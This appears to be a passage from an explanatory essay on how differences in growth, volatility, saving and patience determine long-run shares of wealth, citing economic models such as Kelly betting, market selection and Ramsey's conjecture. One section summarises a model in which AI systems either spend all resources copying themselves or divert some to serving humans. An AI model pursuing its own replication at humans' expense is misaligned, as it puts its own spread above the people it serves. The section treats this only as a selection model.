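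Some countries may be exceptions. Caporale, Gil-Alana and Perez Tellechea, in *Persistence in Real GDP Growth Rates*, estimated how slowly the effects of a shock to growth fade in three countries. For the United States and the United Kingdom, the results were consistent with rapid fading, so the effects add up to a finite total. For Japan they found long memory, meaning the effect fades more slowly than 1/t. If that pattern continued for ever, a single shock would shift Japan's log odds without limit. However, Japan's growth was very fast for decades and then slow, and such a lasting drop can look like long memory in a statistical test.

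Even a century of data may not be enough to show whether a gap in growth rates lasts. Muller, Stock and Watson (2022) modelled output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*. Some countries' relative incomes adjusted so slowly that they might neither converge nor diverge within a hundred years.

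## What happens when growth rates fluctuate

Even a century of data can leave the gap between two growth rates uncertain, partly because growth rates vary from year to year as harvests fail, investments lose money and epidemics pass through populations. This variation adds an element of luck to the running total of the gap, which determines the final shares. It also makes the average yearly return an unreliable guide to which actor will dominate.

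### Average return and long-run log growth

Suppose an actor's size rises by 50 percent in good years and falls by 40 percent in bad years, and each kind of year is equally likely. Its average return is 5 percent a year. But a good year and a bad year together multiply its size by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so in the long run it shrinks by about 5 percent a year. Long-run log growth, the average yearly change in the logarithm of size, correctly measures this decline because yearly growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add.

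The usual model of continuous random growth is geometric Brownian motion, which has two parameters. One is the mean return, μ. The other is the volatility, σ, which is the standard deviation of the yearly return. (Economists also use σ for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good replaces another, but in this section it always means volatility.) Long-run log growth is then

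g = μ − σ²/2,

the mean return minus half the variance. Volatility reduces growth because a loss lowers the logarithm of size by more than an equal percentage gain raises it. A 30 percent gain adds 0.26 to the logarithm and a 30 percent loss takes away 0.36, so the average change is −0.047. The formula, with volatility of 30 percent, gives −0.045.

A volatile actor with a mean return of 8 percent and volatility of 30 percent has long-run log growth of 8 − 4.5, or 3.5 percent a year. A steady actor with a mean return of 5 percent and volatility of 10 percent has long-run log growth of 5 − 0.5, or 4.5 percent a year. The steady actor therefore dominates in the long run, despite its lower mean return.

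The volatile actor looks better if we compare expected sizes instead. After 100 years, its expected size is about 2,980 times its starting size, compared with 148 times for the steady actor. But its median size is only 33 times its starting size, compared with 90 times for the steady actor. A few extremely lucky histories account for most of the volatile actor's expected size, and it has only a 7 percent chance of reaching that size.

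Firms can also fail by pursuing a high average. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that firms which maximise the expected value of their dividends are not the most likely to survive. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve of earnings and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses eventually exhausts the reserve.

Spreading resources can raise long-run growth without raising the mean return. If the volatile actor divided its resources equally among nine independent ventures, each with the original mean return and volatility, and kept rebalancing, its volatility would fall to 10 percent. This would raise its long-run growth from 3.5 to 7.5 percent, and it would overtake the steady actor.

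In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) give an example in which the type with the highest average reproduction dies out. Each AI system either spends all its resources on copying itself or spends a tenth of them on services to humans. In a normal generation, a system that only copies itself has 2 successors and a helpful one has 1.8. On average, a failure hits every system at once in one generation out of twenty, and humans restore only the helpful ones. In that generation, a helpful system has one successor and the others have none.

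| Share of a lineage's systems that help | Average successors per system | Long-run log growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | wiped out at the first failure |
| Half | 1.83 | 57.5% |
| All | 1.76 | 55.8% |

The mixed lineage grows fastest because half its systems survive a failure while the other half take full advantage of normal times. This works only if systems in the same lineage behave differently at the same time. If they all made the same random choice in each generation, mixing would not protect the lineage.

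### How long noise hides a gap

Lo and Zhao state the general result for types whose growth depends on an environment that changes at random, independently from one generation to the next. The change in the logarithm of a type's size over t generations is the sum of t independent random changes. By the strong law of large numbers, that sum divided by t converges to its expected value with probability one. For two types with sizes N₁ and N₂ and long-run log growth g₁ and g₂, this means

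(1/t)·ln(N₁(t)/N₂(t)) → g₁ − g₂.

The type with the higher long-run log growth therefore eventually outnumbers the other by any given factor. The constant-growth result still holds in the limit, with the rate gap Δ now defined as g₁ − g₂.

In practice, the faster-growing actor may take a long time to pull ahead. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao prove that random deviations in the log ratio are of the order of √t, while the gap in growth rates, Δ, contributes Δt. The gap eventually outweighs the noise, but the noise can be much larger early on. The probability that the faster actor has gained ground after t years is Φ(Δ√t/σ_d), where σ_d is the volatility of the difference between the two actors' growth and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

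Only the volatility of the difference in growth rates matters, because a shock that changes both sizes by the same percentage leaves their ratio unchanged. If two actors each have 20 percent volatility and their returns have a correlation of 0.5, the difference also has 20 percent volatility. The table uses that figure, with both actors starting at the same size.

| Years | Gap of 1 point: faster actor is ahead | Gap of 1 point: faster actor has over 99% | No gap: either actor has over 99% |
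|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 69% | 4% | 2% |
| 400 | 84% | 44% | 25% |
| 1,600 | 98% | 92% | 57% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% |

When average growth rates differ by one percentage point, the slower-growing actor is still ahead after a century in almost a third of cases. On average, the lead changes for the last time after 400 years, and there is an 11 percent chance that the last change comes after more than 1,000 years.

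A faster actor that starts out small also has to catch up. If its initial size is a fraction z₀ of its rival's, Lo and Zhao prove that the expected time until it draws level is at least

ln(1/z₀)/Δ.

This is exactly the time needed under constant growth. The expected time can be longer than the bound because growth in discrete steps may carry the actor past its rival instead of exactly level with it.

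The expected time to draw level is a poor forecast for any single case. For an actor one hundredth the size of its rival, with a growth-rate gap of one percentage point and 20 percent volatility in the difference, it is 460 years. Half of these actors would draw level within about 325 years, but some would take far longer. The standard deviation is about 430 years.

When the competing types are similar, selection can be slower still. In the example above, a lineage in which 45 percent of systems help grows only 0.03 percentage points per generation slower than one with the best mix. Lo and Zhao simulated three related cases and measured how long an AI population's average behaviour took to come within five percentage points of the best mix. The median time ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations.

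Observers face the same difficulty when they try to identify the faster actor from past results. Investors often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, the mean return divided by its standard deviation. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, put the Sharpe ratio of holding the S&P index of American shares at about 0.5. A strategy with a ratio of 0.6 would be a fifth better, but confirming this at two standard deviations would take roughly 400 years of returns. They calculate the number of years as (s/ΔS)², where s is the number of standard deviations required and ΔS is the difference in Sharpe ratios, so halving the difference quadruples the time needed.

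### Concentration by chance

Even if two actors have the same long-run log growth, their shares tend to become very unequal. The log odds follow a random walk with no trend, and its typical distance from the starting point grows like √t. With 20 percent volatility in the difference between their growth rates, there is little chance that one actor has over 99 percent of the total after a century, but an 82 percent chance after 10,000 years. At a sufficiently late date, one actor almost certainly holds nearly everything, although the long-run growth rates don't determine which one.

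*Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz and Fernholz, 2014) proves a similar result for any number of households. The households live forever and have the same wages, patience and investment ability, but each invests partly in its own risky asset and cannot share that risk with the others. The richest household's share of total wealth, averaged over time, still tends to one.

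The proof compares the growth of total wealth with that of a single household. While many households hold wealth, their gains and losses partly cancel, so the total is less volatile than any one fortune. This raises the total's log growth above a household's by

½Γ²(1 − Σsᵢ²),

where Γ is the volatility of a household's wealth and sᵢ is household i's share. For a million equally rich households with 10 percent volatility, the difference is about half a percentage point a year. It can't last, because total wealth is never more than a million times the richest household's wealth, and the richest household's long-run log growth is the same as everyone else's. The difference must therefore average out to zero over time. That requires the sum of squared shares to average one, which happens only if a single household has almost everything most of the time.

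The household with the largest share changes over time. A random walk without a trend eventually returns to its starting point, so another household always catches up with the leader and overtakes it, though each lead may last longer than the previous one. Fernholz and Fernholz prove that the largest share keeps falling to one half or below, however much time has passed, and keeps coming arbitrarily close to one.

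Wealth concentrates faster when volatility is higher. Fernholz and Fernholz simulated a million households that started with equal wealth. With 5 percent volatility, the richest 1 percent of households held just under a quarter of all wealth after 1,000 years. With 10 percent, they held a third within 300 years and nearly 80 percent after 1,000. With 20 percent, they held over a third within a century and practically all of it within 600 years. Concentration in a single household took longer and was much less stable. In a run with 20 percent volatility, one household held nearly all the wealth after a little over 1,000 years, but about 500 years later the richest household held less than a fifth.

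These figures describe a deliberately extreme case, since real families divide estates and pay taxes. Any mechanism that makes large fortunes grow more slowly than small ones can stop the concentration. The result still weakens the common inference that an actor with nearly everything grew faster because of some lasting advantage. It may simply be the luckiest of many equals, and its share alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

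### The Kelly rule

An investor can choose how much risk to take, and therefore has some control over long-run log growth. In 1956 John Kelly worked out how a gambler who bets repeatedly at fixed odds can maximise it. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a bet on heads pays even money. Staking a fraction f of one's wealth on each toss gives a log growth of

0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f).

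Log growth is highest at f = 0.2, where wealth grows by 2 percent per toss. Staking 40 percent doubles the expected gain on each toss, from 4 to 8 percent, but makes log growth slightly negative. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth after any number of tosses, but leads to ruin the first time the coin lands tails.

A gambler can also follow the Kelly rule without looking at the odds, by dividing all of their wealth among the outcomes in proportion to each one's probability. Here that means betting 60 percent on heads and 40 percent on tails. At even money, this multiplies wealth by 1.2 on heads and 0.8 on tails, as if the gambler had staked 20 percent on heads.

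Under this rule, a gambler with mistaken beliefs can outperform one with correct beliefs. Suppose one gambler wrongly thinks the chance of heads is 55 percent and applies the Kelly rule to that belief. This gambler stakes 10 percent of their wealth on each toss, and their wealth grows by 1.5 percent per toss. Another gambler who knows the true probability but stakes 40 percent slowly loses money. Over a long series of tosses, the misinformed gambler ends up with nearly all of the pair's wealth.

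### Whether markets select accurate beliefs

Economists have long argued that markets shift wealth towards people who predict well, so that prices eventually reflect accurate beliefs. They call this the market selection hypothesis. Markets differ from Kelly's casino because the traders' own bets determine the odds.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, work through a simple case. In each period one of two states, A or B, occurs, and traders can buy one asset that pays only in A and another that pays only in B. Everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth and divides the savings between the assets in proportion to the probabilities they assign to the states. The price of the A asset, relative to the sum of the two prices, is then the average of the traders' probabilities for A, weighted by wealth. Suppose A and B are equally likely, one trader knows this, and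 another believes that A has a 60 percent chance. Whenever A occurs, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's changes by a factor of 0.5/0.6, and whenever B occurs, by a factor of 0.5/0.4. On average, its logarithm rises by

½·ln(0.5/0.6) + ½·ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204.

The accurate trader therefore has an advantage of about 2 percentage points per period and eventually holds nearly all the wealth, so the price converges to the true probability. If nobody's beliefs are correct, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price converges to that trader's mistaken estimate. Distance from the truth means relative entropy, the expected loss in log growth from betting on the wrong probabilities.

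If the other trader believed that A had a 51 percent chance instead of 60 percent, the error would be one tenth as large, but the accurate trader's advantage would fall to about one hundredth, or 0.02 points per period. At constant growth, the accurate trader would take about 225 periods to go from half the wealth to 99 percent against the trader who believes 60 percent, and about 23,000 against the one who believes 51 percent.

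Blume and Easley proved a more general result in 1992. According to Sandroni's (2000) summary in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, if all traders save by the same rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. If nobody maximises expected log wealth, the most accurate traders can lose to less accurate ones, as in the coin example. But Sandroni showed that the most accurate traders win when traders discount the future at the same rate and choose how much to save.

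Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to economies with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. If total consumption is bounded, survival in these economies depends only on beliefs and patience, not on attitudes to risk, because people sell claims on events they think unlikely and buy claims on events they think likely. A trader with wrong beliefs thus gives up consumption in the sequences of events that tend to occur. Patience can make up for wrong beliefs. In the two-state example, a trader who puts the probability at 60 percent but values next year's consumption at 98 percent of this year's would narrowly outlast an accurate trader who values it at 96 percent.

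In incomplete markets, some of these trades are impossible, and selection can fail. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, Blume and Easley (2010) describe a case in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Rational traders respond by consuming more now and saving less. That choice is best for them, but because the optimists save more, the rational traders' share of wealth shrinks until it is negligible. Blume and Easley add that selection can also fail when consumption grows too quickly, or when beliefs are correlated with patience.

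Some models have no single winner. Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini (2016), in *Long-run Heterogeneity in an Exchange Economy with Fixed-Mix Traders*, study investors who keep a fixed proportion of their wealth in each asset. Investors with different beliefs typically coexist in the long run, and prices keep fluctuating.

### How quickly markets select

Even where selection works in theory, it may be too slow to have shaped today's markets. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) modelled investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. If their preferences are identical, those with incorrect beliefs eventually lose out, but with realistic parameters Yan found the process "excessively slow". Small differences in preferences can also reverse the outcome, letting an investor with persistently wrong beliefs dominate.

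Selection may be much faster when investors can misjudge many stocks. Fedyk and Walden (2007), in *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces*, found that the time needed to wipe out irrational investors is often inversely proportional to the number of stocks. If it takes 500 years with one stock, it takes about one year with 500, because each mistaken bet widens the gap in growth rates between rational and irrational investors. With parameters based on US stocks, whose returns are far from independent, they estimated about fifty years. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, calculated that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of their wealth in about 25 years. If that loss is relative to rational investors, it corresponds to a gap in growth rates of about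 12 percentage points a year.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Yan's investors misjudge one quantity, while the investors in the multi-stock models make many mistakes, and the losses add up. Markets could therefore take only decades to remove investors who are badly wrong about many stocks, but centuries to separate strategies that differ slightly. The faster estimates also depend on the same investors repeating the same mistakes without learning, giving up or handing their money to someone else.

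In *Dreamtime Finance*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the best strategies are nowhere near dominating finance. He considers the century or more that large markets have existed far too short for that. As evidence, he cites the economist John Cochrane's finding that movements in the overall prices of stocks, houses and other broad asset classes do little to predict their future payouts. Hanson thinks that investors close to the Kelly rule would move prices only when expected payouts changed. But Cochrane attributes the movements to changes in the returns that investors demand for waiting and bearing risk, and doesn't take them as evidence that markets ignore information. If Hanson is right about how Kelly investors behave, the movements show that such investors don't yet set prices, but not that a faster-growing strategy is gradually replacing the current ones.

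Scholl and colleagues' simulated market supports Hanson on timing but not on the final outcome. It contains value investors, who buy shares that look cheap, trend followers, who buy shares that are rising, and noise traders, who trade largely at random. After 200 simulated years, the division of wealth among them was often more than 20 percent away from its equilibrium, and substantial shifts took longer than a century. But near that equilibrium, a strategy's return falls as more money follows it, so at equilibrium all three strategies earn about 2 percent a year and none takes over. The simulation did not include a Kelly investor, so it does not show whether one would displace the others.

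Hanson predicts that funds that follow something close to the Kelly rule and reinvest most of their gains will eventually dominate prices, unless the world coordinates to block them. He doesn't estimate how long this would take. Reinvestment matters because a fund that earns the highest return but pays most of it out can lose share to a fund that earns less and keeps it all. Hanson thinks the main obstacle is that few funds are able and willing to keep reinvesting. He argues that many people would gladly set up trusts that accumulate money long after their deaths, but that societies refuse to enforce many such arrangements.

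## Differences in saving and spending

Reinvestment matters even when nobody is a better investor than anyone else. If everyone can buy the same assets, all fortunes earn the same return, r, and an owner who spends a fraction c of their wealth each year has a growth rate of r − c. The return cancels out when we compare two owners, so the gap in growth rates is the difference between their spending rates:

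Δ = (r − c₁) − (r − c₂) = c₂ − c₁.

Suppose two people start with equal wealth and both earn 5 percent a year, but one spends 1 percent of their wealth each year and the other 2 percent. Their wealth grows at 4 and 3 percent, so the thriftier person has 99 percent of their combined wealth after 460 years. The thriftier person spends half as much as the other at first, the same amount after 69 years, and more from then on.

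Economists usually trace such differences to patience, which they describe with a rate of time preference, ρ, the yearly rate at which a person discounts future wellbeing. A patient person has a low ρ. In the simplest case, someone who lives entirely off their wealth and values each percentage increase in consumption equally does best by spending a fraction ρ of that wealth each year. The growth rates of two such people's wealth then differ by the difference between their values of ρ.

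More patient people tend to be wealthier. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2019), Epper, Fehr and colleagues measured how people in Denmark traded off earlier and later payments of real money, and found a large association between patience and position in the country's wealth distribution. This doesn't show that patience causes wealth, since having savings can also make it easier to wait.

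### Ramsey's conjecture

A small investor can treat the rate of return as constant, but in a whole economy the return depends on how much everyone saves. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, considered a society whose members differ in patience and conjectured that it would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." His reasoning covered only an economy in which wealth and consumption had already become constant.

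In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of the conjecture for that case. He assumed that households could not borrow, and showed that the only possible constant state is one in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household consumes exactly its wage. He did not establish whether an economy that starts in a different state eventually reaches this one. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it does.

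Their model has a fixed number of households that live for ever, foresee all future prices and supply equal amounts of labour. Firms hire the labour and rent the households' capital. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less to output because there are no extra workers to use it, so the return falls and the wage rises. Household h's capital, kₕ, changes according to

dkₕ/dt = (r − δ)kₕ + w − cₕ,

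where r is here the rent on capital, δ the rate at which capital wears out, w the wage and cₕ the household's consumption in units of output. Capital holdings can't be negative, and one household is more patient than all the others.

A household that owns capital plans to increase its consumption over time if the net return, r − δ, exceeds its discount rate, ρ, and to reduce it if the net return is lower. While the net return is above the most patient household's ρ, that household keeps saving, which adds capital and lowers the return. If the net return is below that ρ, even the most patient household runs down its capital, and the return rises as capital becomes scarcer. The net return therefore settles at the most patient household's ρ. Every other household finds that return too low to justify waiting, so it spends its capital.

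Mitra and Sorger proved that the most patient household owns all the capital from some finite date onwards, whatever the initial distribution. This is a stronger result than the one for two fortunes that grow at constant rates, where the slower owner's share approaches zero without reaching it. The other households can run out of capital completely because they have wages. As long as such a household owns capital, its planned consumption keeps falling. If it never ran out, its consumption would eventually drop below its wage, and it would accumulate savings it never meant to use. It does better to spend all its capital by some date and live on its wage afterwards.

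This can happen quickly. Suppose the net return has settled at 3 percent, and a household has a ρ of 4 percent and savings worth five years' wages. The household again values each percentage increase in consumption equally. Its best plan is to start by consuming about 42 percent more than its wage and then cut consumption by 1 percent a year. The savings run out after 35 years. Savings worth twenty years' wages would last 74 years. Both times are far shorter than the 460 years in the example of the two owners, although the difference in impatience is again only one percentage point.

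The households that end up without capital still receive a large part of the economy's income. If there are 100 households and wages make up 65 percent of all income, the 99 without capital receive about 64 percent of it. Their wage is higher when the owner is more patient, because a more patient owner accepts a lower return and so accumulates more capital for them to work with. Their consumption settles at a constant, positive level even though their share of wealth is zero.

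This outcome depends on the ban on borrowing. According to Mitra and Sorger, Truman Bewley studied an economy with complete markets, in which households can borrow against their future wages. There, everyone except the most patient household eventually consumes nothing, because the impatient households have in effect sold their future wages to pay for earlier consumption.

### When less patient households keep some capital

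Mitra and Sorger's theorem treats time as continuous. If households instead make decisions once per period, capital and prices can move in cycles or even chaotically, and some impatient households' capital may not converge to zero. Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014), in *On Ramsey equilibrium*, constructed an example in which the most patient household runs out of capital infinitely often. They also gave a condition on the production function that guarantees that this household eventually owns everything. Their example refutes the general claim for discrete time, but it isn't evidence that real economies behave this way. People can change their spending at almost any time, so the continuous version is at least as natural a description.

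Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, added a more realistic complication by modelling population growth as the arrival of new households that live forever but start with no wealth. They assumed that capital can replace labour fairly easily. Measured per person, their economy has a single long-run state, which takes one of two forms. Either the most patient households own all the capital, as Ramsey expected, or some less patient households also keep some. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital moves the economy from the first form to the second.

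Population growth can have this effect because newcomers need capital but bring none. Existing owners must keep adding to their holdings to supply it, and they do so only while the return on capital exceeds their rate of impatience. That return may also be high enough to make somewhat less patient households save.

Other models change the assumptions about households. In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998), a fraction of people die each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is drawn at random. More patient people are richer on average, but they don't end up with all the wealth, because a patient person may have an impatient heir. *On impatience, temptation and Ramsey's conjecture* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2017) keeps differences in patience but adds temptation and the effort of resisting it. In that model, wealth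 commonly remains spread across several groups in the long run.

A difference in saving concentrates wealth only if the same owner, or a succession of similar owners, maintains it. Ramsey's conjecture meets this condition by assuming that households live forever and never change.

### Full automation

Two things soften the result in Ramsey's economy. The return on capital falls as the patient household accumulates more of it, which stops the household's wealth from growing, and everyone else has a wage. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would weaken both. Their essay revisits the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it.

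Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When there are more hammers than workers can use, an extra hammer is worth less and an extra worker is worth more. The rich therefore lowered their own returns and raised other people's wages when they accumulated capital. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, extra capital no longer needs workers to be productive. Returns need not fall much, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital rises towards 100 percent. Trammell and Patel don't claim that wages must fall to nothing, and they later added that wages might be very high in absolute terms. But wage earners lose their large share of total income, so the distribution of income comes to match the distribution of capital.

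The existing inequality would then persist if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, because all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient of income, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it, might settle at about 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. Any lasting difference in saving or returns would push the coefficient higher still.

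Trammell and Patel expect both kinds of difference. Rich people have historically saved a larger share of their income than poor people. Piketty attributed this to the costs of subsistence, but Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, since the share saved keeps rising with income even among people far above subsistence. They argue that if some people persistently save more, for any reason, their wealth will eventually outgrow everyone else's, including that of people who started richer.

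High returns would speed this up if people save a fixed fraction of their income. If an owner's only income is the return on capital, their wealth then grows at that fraction times r. The growth rates for an owner who saves 90 percent of income and one who saves 80 percent therefore differ by a tenth of r.

| Return on capital | Rate gap | Years from 50 to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.5 points | 919 |
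| 30 percent | 3 points | 153 |
| 100 percent | 10 points | 46 |

The table assumes that the difference in saving persists when returns change. If both owners instead spend fixed fractions of their wealth, a higher return makes both richer but does not affect the relative gap between them.

Trammell and Patel also question whether everyone can buy the same assets. Young firms often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Large investors can also spread the fixed cost of research and advice over more money. Larger fortunes then grow faster, and a poor but patient owner may never catch up.

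They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to people who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly as the Kelly rule prescribes, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way. Starting wealth matters mainly because returns are unequal. If returns are equal, an owner who starts with less but saves more still overtakes the others but takes longer to do so.

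### Heirs, appetites and falling returns

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objected that easy automation is not enough for capital to grow without limit. People stop adding to their capital once its return, after depreciation, falls to the minimum they require for postponing consumption. Rapid progress also speeds up depreciation by making machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers require a 3 percent return, capital must always yield more than 33 percent before depreciation to keep growing, however much has accumulated. If the yield falls below that, capital stops growing and workers keep a positive share of income, perhaps 20 or 30 percent.

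This is a good reason to doubt that the wage share must vanish, but it doesn't spread ownership. Albrecht measures inequality mainly by how income divides between capital and labour, and treats all savers as equally patient. If their patience differs, his stopping point is Ramsey's steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital. Falling returns would limit how far that household's wealth grows, but less patient owners would continue to sell.

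The economist Alex Imas raised a different doubt in a debate with Trammell on Patel's podcast in June 2026. He argued that if people have nearly as much as they want, returns fall, and rich people have less reason to invest and more reason to consume. He said business magnates have typically accumulated a fortune partly for the admiration of their peers, then bought things or built libraries before dying. Imas accepted that someone who wanted to accumulate wealth for its own sake would behave as Trammell and Patel expect, but he thought most people don't have that preference.

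Trammell replied that the exceptions matter more than the typical case. People whose desire for wealth never fades will save the most, and in the long run they will hold most of the wealth. He said such people already exist, and some are motivated by something other than greed, such as a wish for religious or political influence, or a philanthropic aim that more money always advances. Patel added that a few such people would be enough to produce this result.

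The replicator equation supports Patel on this point. Suppose that owners of 99.9 percent of all wealth spend 4 percent of it a year, and the owners of the remaining 0.1 percent spend 1 percent. At equal returns, the thrifty group owns half of all wealth after 230 years. The typical owner's behaviour at the start hardly affects this outcome, but the thrifty group has to stay thrifty for more than two centuries.

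No individual has lived that long, so the argument depends on heirs. According to Trammell, past accumulators failed to take over because of "dissipation shocks", in which children squandered a fortune or a foundation spent it. Even moderate shocks can cancel the advantage of spending less. With a new generation every 30 years, a family that spends one percentage point less of its wealth a year than its rivals gains 35 percent on them per generation. It loses that whole gain if it wastes a further 26 percent of the fortune at each succession.

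Patel suggested another reason why the Rockefellers' heirs don't own everything. Before index funds, it was very hard to make a fortune grow even as fast as the economy. A small fraction of the firms that existed a century ago accounts for most of the value created since, and investors who missed them fell behind. On this account, unequal returns far outweighed any differences in saving, so cheap index funds could make patience matter more than it used to.

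Dividing an estate also reduces each heir's fortune. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* notes that a fortune split among four children each generation shrinks to quarters and then sixteenths. If spouses bring no wealth of their own and generations are 30 years apart, this lowers the growth rate of each heir's wealth by (ln 4)/30, or 4.6 percentage points a year, which is much larger than most plausible differences in spending. But Alexander doubts that division would prevent concentration, because some owners would choose not to divide their fortunes. Splitting an estate also leaves the family's combined share unchanged.

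The essay Alexander was replying to had predicted that the distribution of wealth would freeze, because everyone would have equally good AI advisers and earn the same return. He pointed out that differences in saving would create new inequalities even among people who start with nothing. In his deliberately extreme example, everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the first year's income has $25 million a year later, while someone who spends it all has only the next $50,000.

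Trammell and Patel expect heirs to become less of an obstacle to the growth of family fortunes. When most income came from work, a family that had squandered its fortune could earn another, but in a fully automated economy it might never recover. They predict that owners will respond by putting wealth in trusts that restrict what descendants can spend. Charitable foundations could grow too. US law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year. A foundation that spends the minimum would not grow at a 5 percent return, but would grow by about 25 percent a year at a 30 percent return.

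Longer lives would have a similar effect. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that ageing would probably be solved in a world so advanced, so the rich would leave no inheritances to tax or waste. He calls the step from Trammell and Patel's assumptions to their conclusion "basic math", but thinks the assumptions are unlikely to hold. They include that property rights survive and that humans, rather than AIs, remain the main owners of capital.

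### Fixed costs

So far, richer owners have spent more in proportion to their wealth. Some costs, such as food and shelter, don't rise that way. If an owner spends a fixed amount C each year and earns a constant return r, wealth changes by rW − C a year, and the solution is

W(t) = (W₀ − C/r)·exp(rt) + C/r.

The outcome depends on whether starting wealth, W₀, is above or below C/r, the sum whose return equals the cost. Above that threshold, wealth grows forever, at a rate that approaches r. Below it, the owner has to sell capital to cover the cost, which reduces the next year's income, and the capital eventually runs out.

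With a return of 5 percent, the threshold is 20 times annual costs. The table compares each owner's fortune with what it would have become if the owner had spent nothing.

| Starting wealth, in years of costs | Long-run result at a 5 percent return |
|---|---|
| 10 | ruined after 14 years |
| 19 | ruined after 60 years |
| 20 | constant wealth, so the share tends to zero |
| 21 | keeps 5 percent |
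| 25 | keeps 20 percent |
| 40 | keeps 50 percent |
| 100 | keeps 80 percent |
| 1,000 | keeps 98 percent |

An owner who starts with 100 years' costs thus eventually has one fifth less than if nobody had spent anything from the fortune. In the first year, this owner spends 1 percent of their wealth, the same as someone who spends 1 percent every year. After a century, the first owner still has 80 percent of what they would have had without spending, while the second has 37 percent and will eventually have almost none. Spending lowers the first owner's growth rate by C/W, which shrinks exponentially as wealth grows, so the reduction adds up to only ln 1.25, or 22 point-years, over all future time. The second owner's growth rate is always one point lower, so the total reduction grows without limit.

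Fixed costs therefore can't explain how one of several rich owners comes to hold nearly all the wealth. Suppose two people have the same yearly costs, and one starts with enough wealth to cover 100 years of them while the other has enough for 1,000. The richer person starts with 10 times as much wealth as the other and ends with 12.25 times as much. Subsistence costs can ruin the poor and slightly widen the differences among the rich, but ever-growing inequality among people above the threshold must have another source, such as spending that rises with wealth or unequal returns.

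Higher returns lower the threshold. At a 30 percent return it is only 3.3 years' costs, and someone who starts with 100 years' worth loses about 3 percent of their share. A wage lowers it too, because only the part of C that the wage doesn't cover must come from wealth. If automation removed wages but raised returns, people with modest savings might keep most of their share, while people with none would depend on support from others.

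The same calculation qualifies Trammell's claim that people with limited wants will end up with little of the wealth. Someone who is content with a fixed standard of living and leaves the rest invested loses only a bounded part of their share. Their share shrinks toward zero only if they keep spending or giving away a fraction of their wealth, perhaps because they have little use for a larger fortune.

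Costs may also rise over time. If they grow at a rate h below r, the threshold becomes C/(r − h), where C is the cost in the first year. With a 5 percent return and costs that rise by 3 percent a year, the threshold is 50 times the first year's costs, so an owner who starts with 100 times those costs loses half instead of a fifth. If costs grow at the same rate as the return, no fortune is large enough, and the same owner is ruined after exactly 100 years.

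## What a ceiling on growth does to shares

A fortune that earns a constant return can grow for ever, but most things that compound eventually run short of something, such as food, land or customers. Growth then slows and stops at a ceiling, which is called saturation. Depending on how the ceiling works, the slower actor may regain all the share it lost, keep the share it has when growth stops, or go on losing share until it has almost none.

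### Separate ceilings

Suppose each actor has a ceiling of its own, Kᵢ, and the actors don't compete, like plants spreading over two different islands. Each then follows its own logistic curve:

dxᵢ/dt = rᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ),

where xᵢ is the actor's size and rᵢ is its growth rate when it is far below its ceiling. Both actors end up at their ceilings, so the first actor's final share is K₁/(K₁ + K₂). The growth rates affect only how long this takes.

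Suppose two actors start at equal size, with equal ceilings 1,000 times higher and initial growth rates of 10 and 5 percent a year. The faster actor has 91 percent of the total after 50 years, and its share peaks at 94 percent around year 70. By then it has reached half its ceiling, while the slower actor has reached only 3 percent of its own, so from that point the slower actor has the higher growth rate. The faster actor's share falls to 88 percent by year 100 and 61 percent by year 150, and eventually returns to half.

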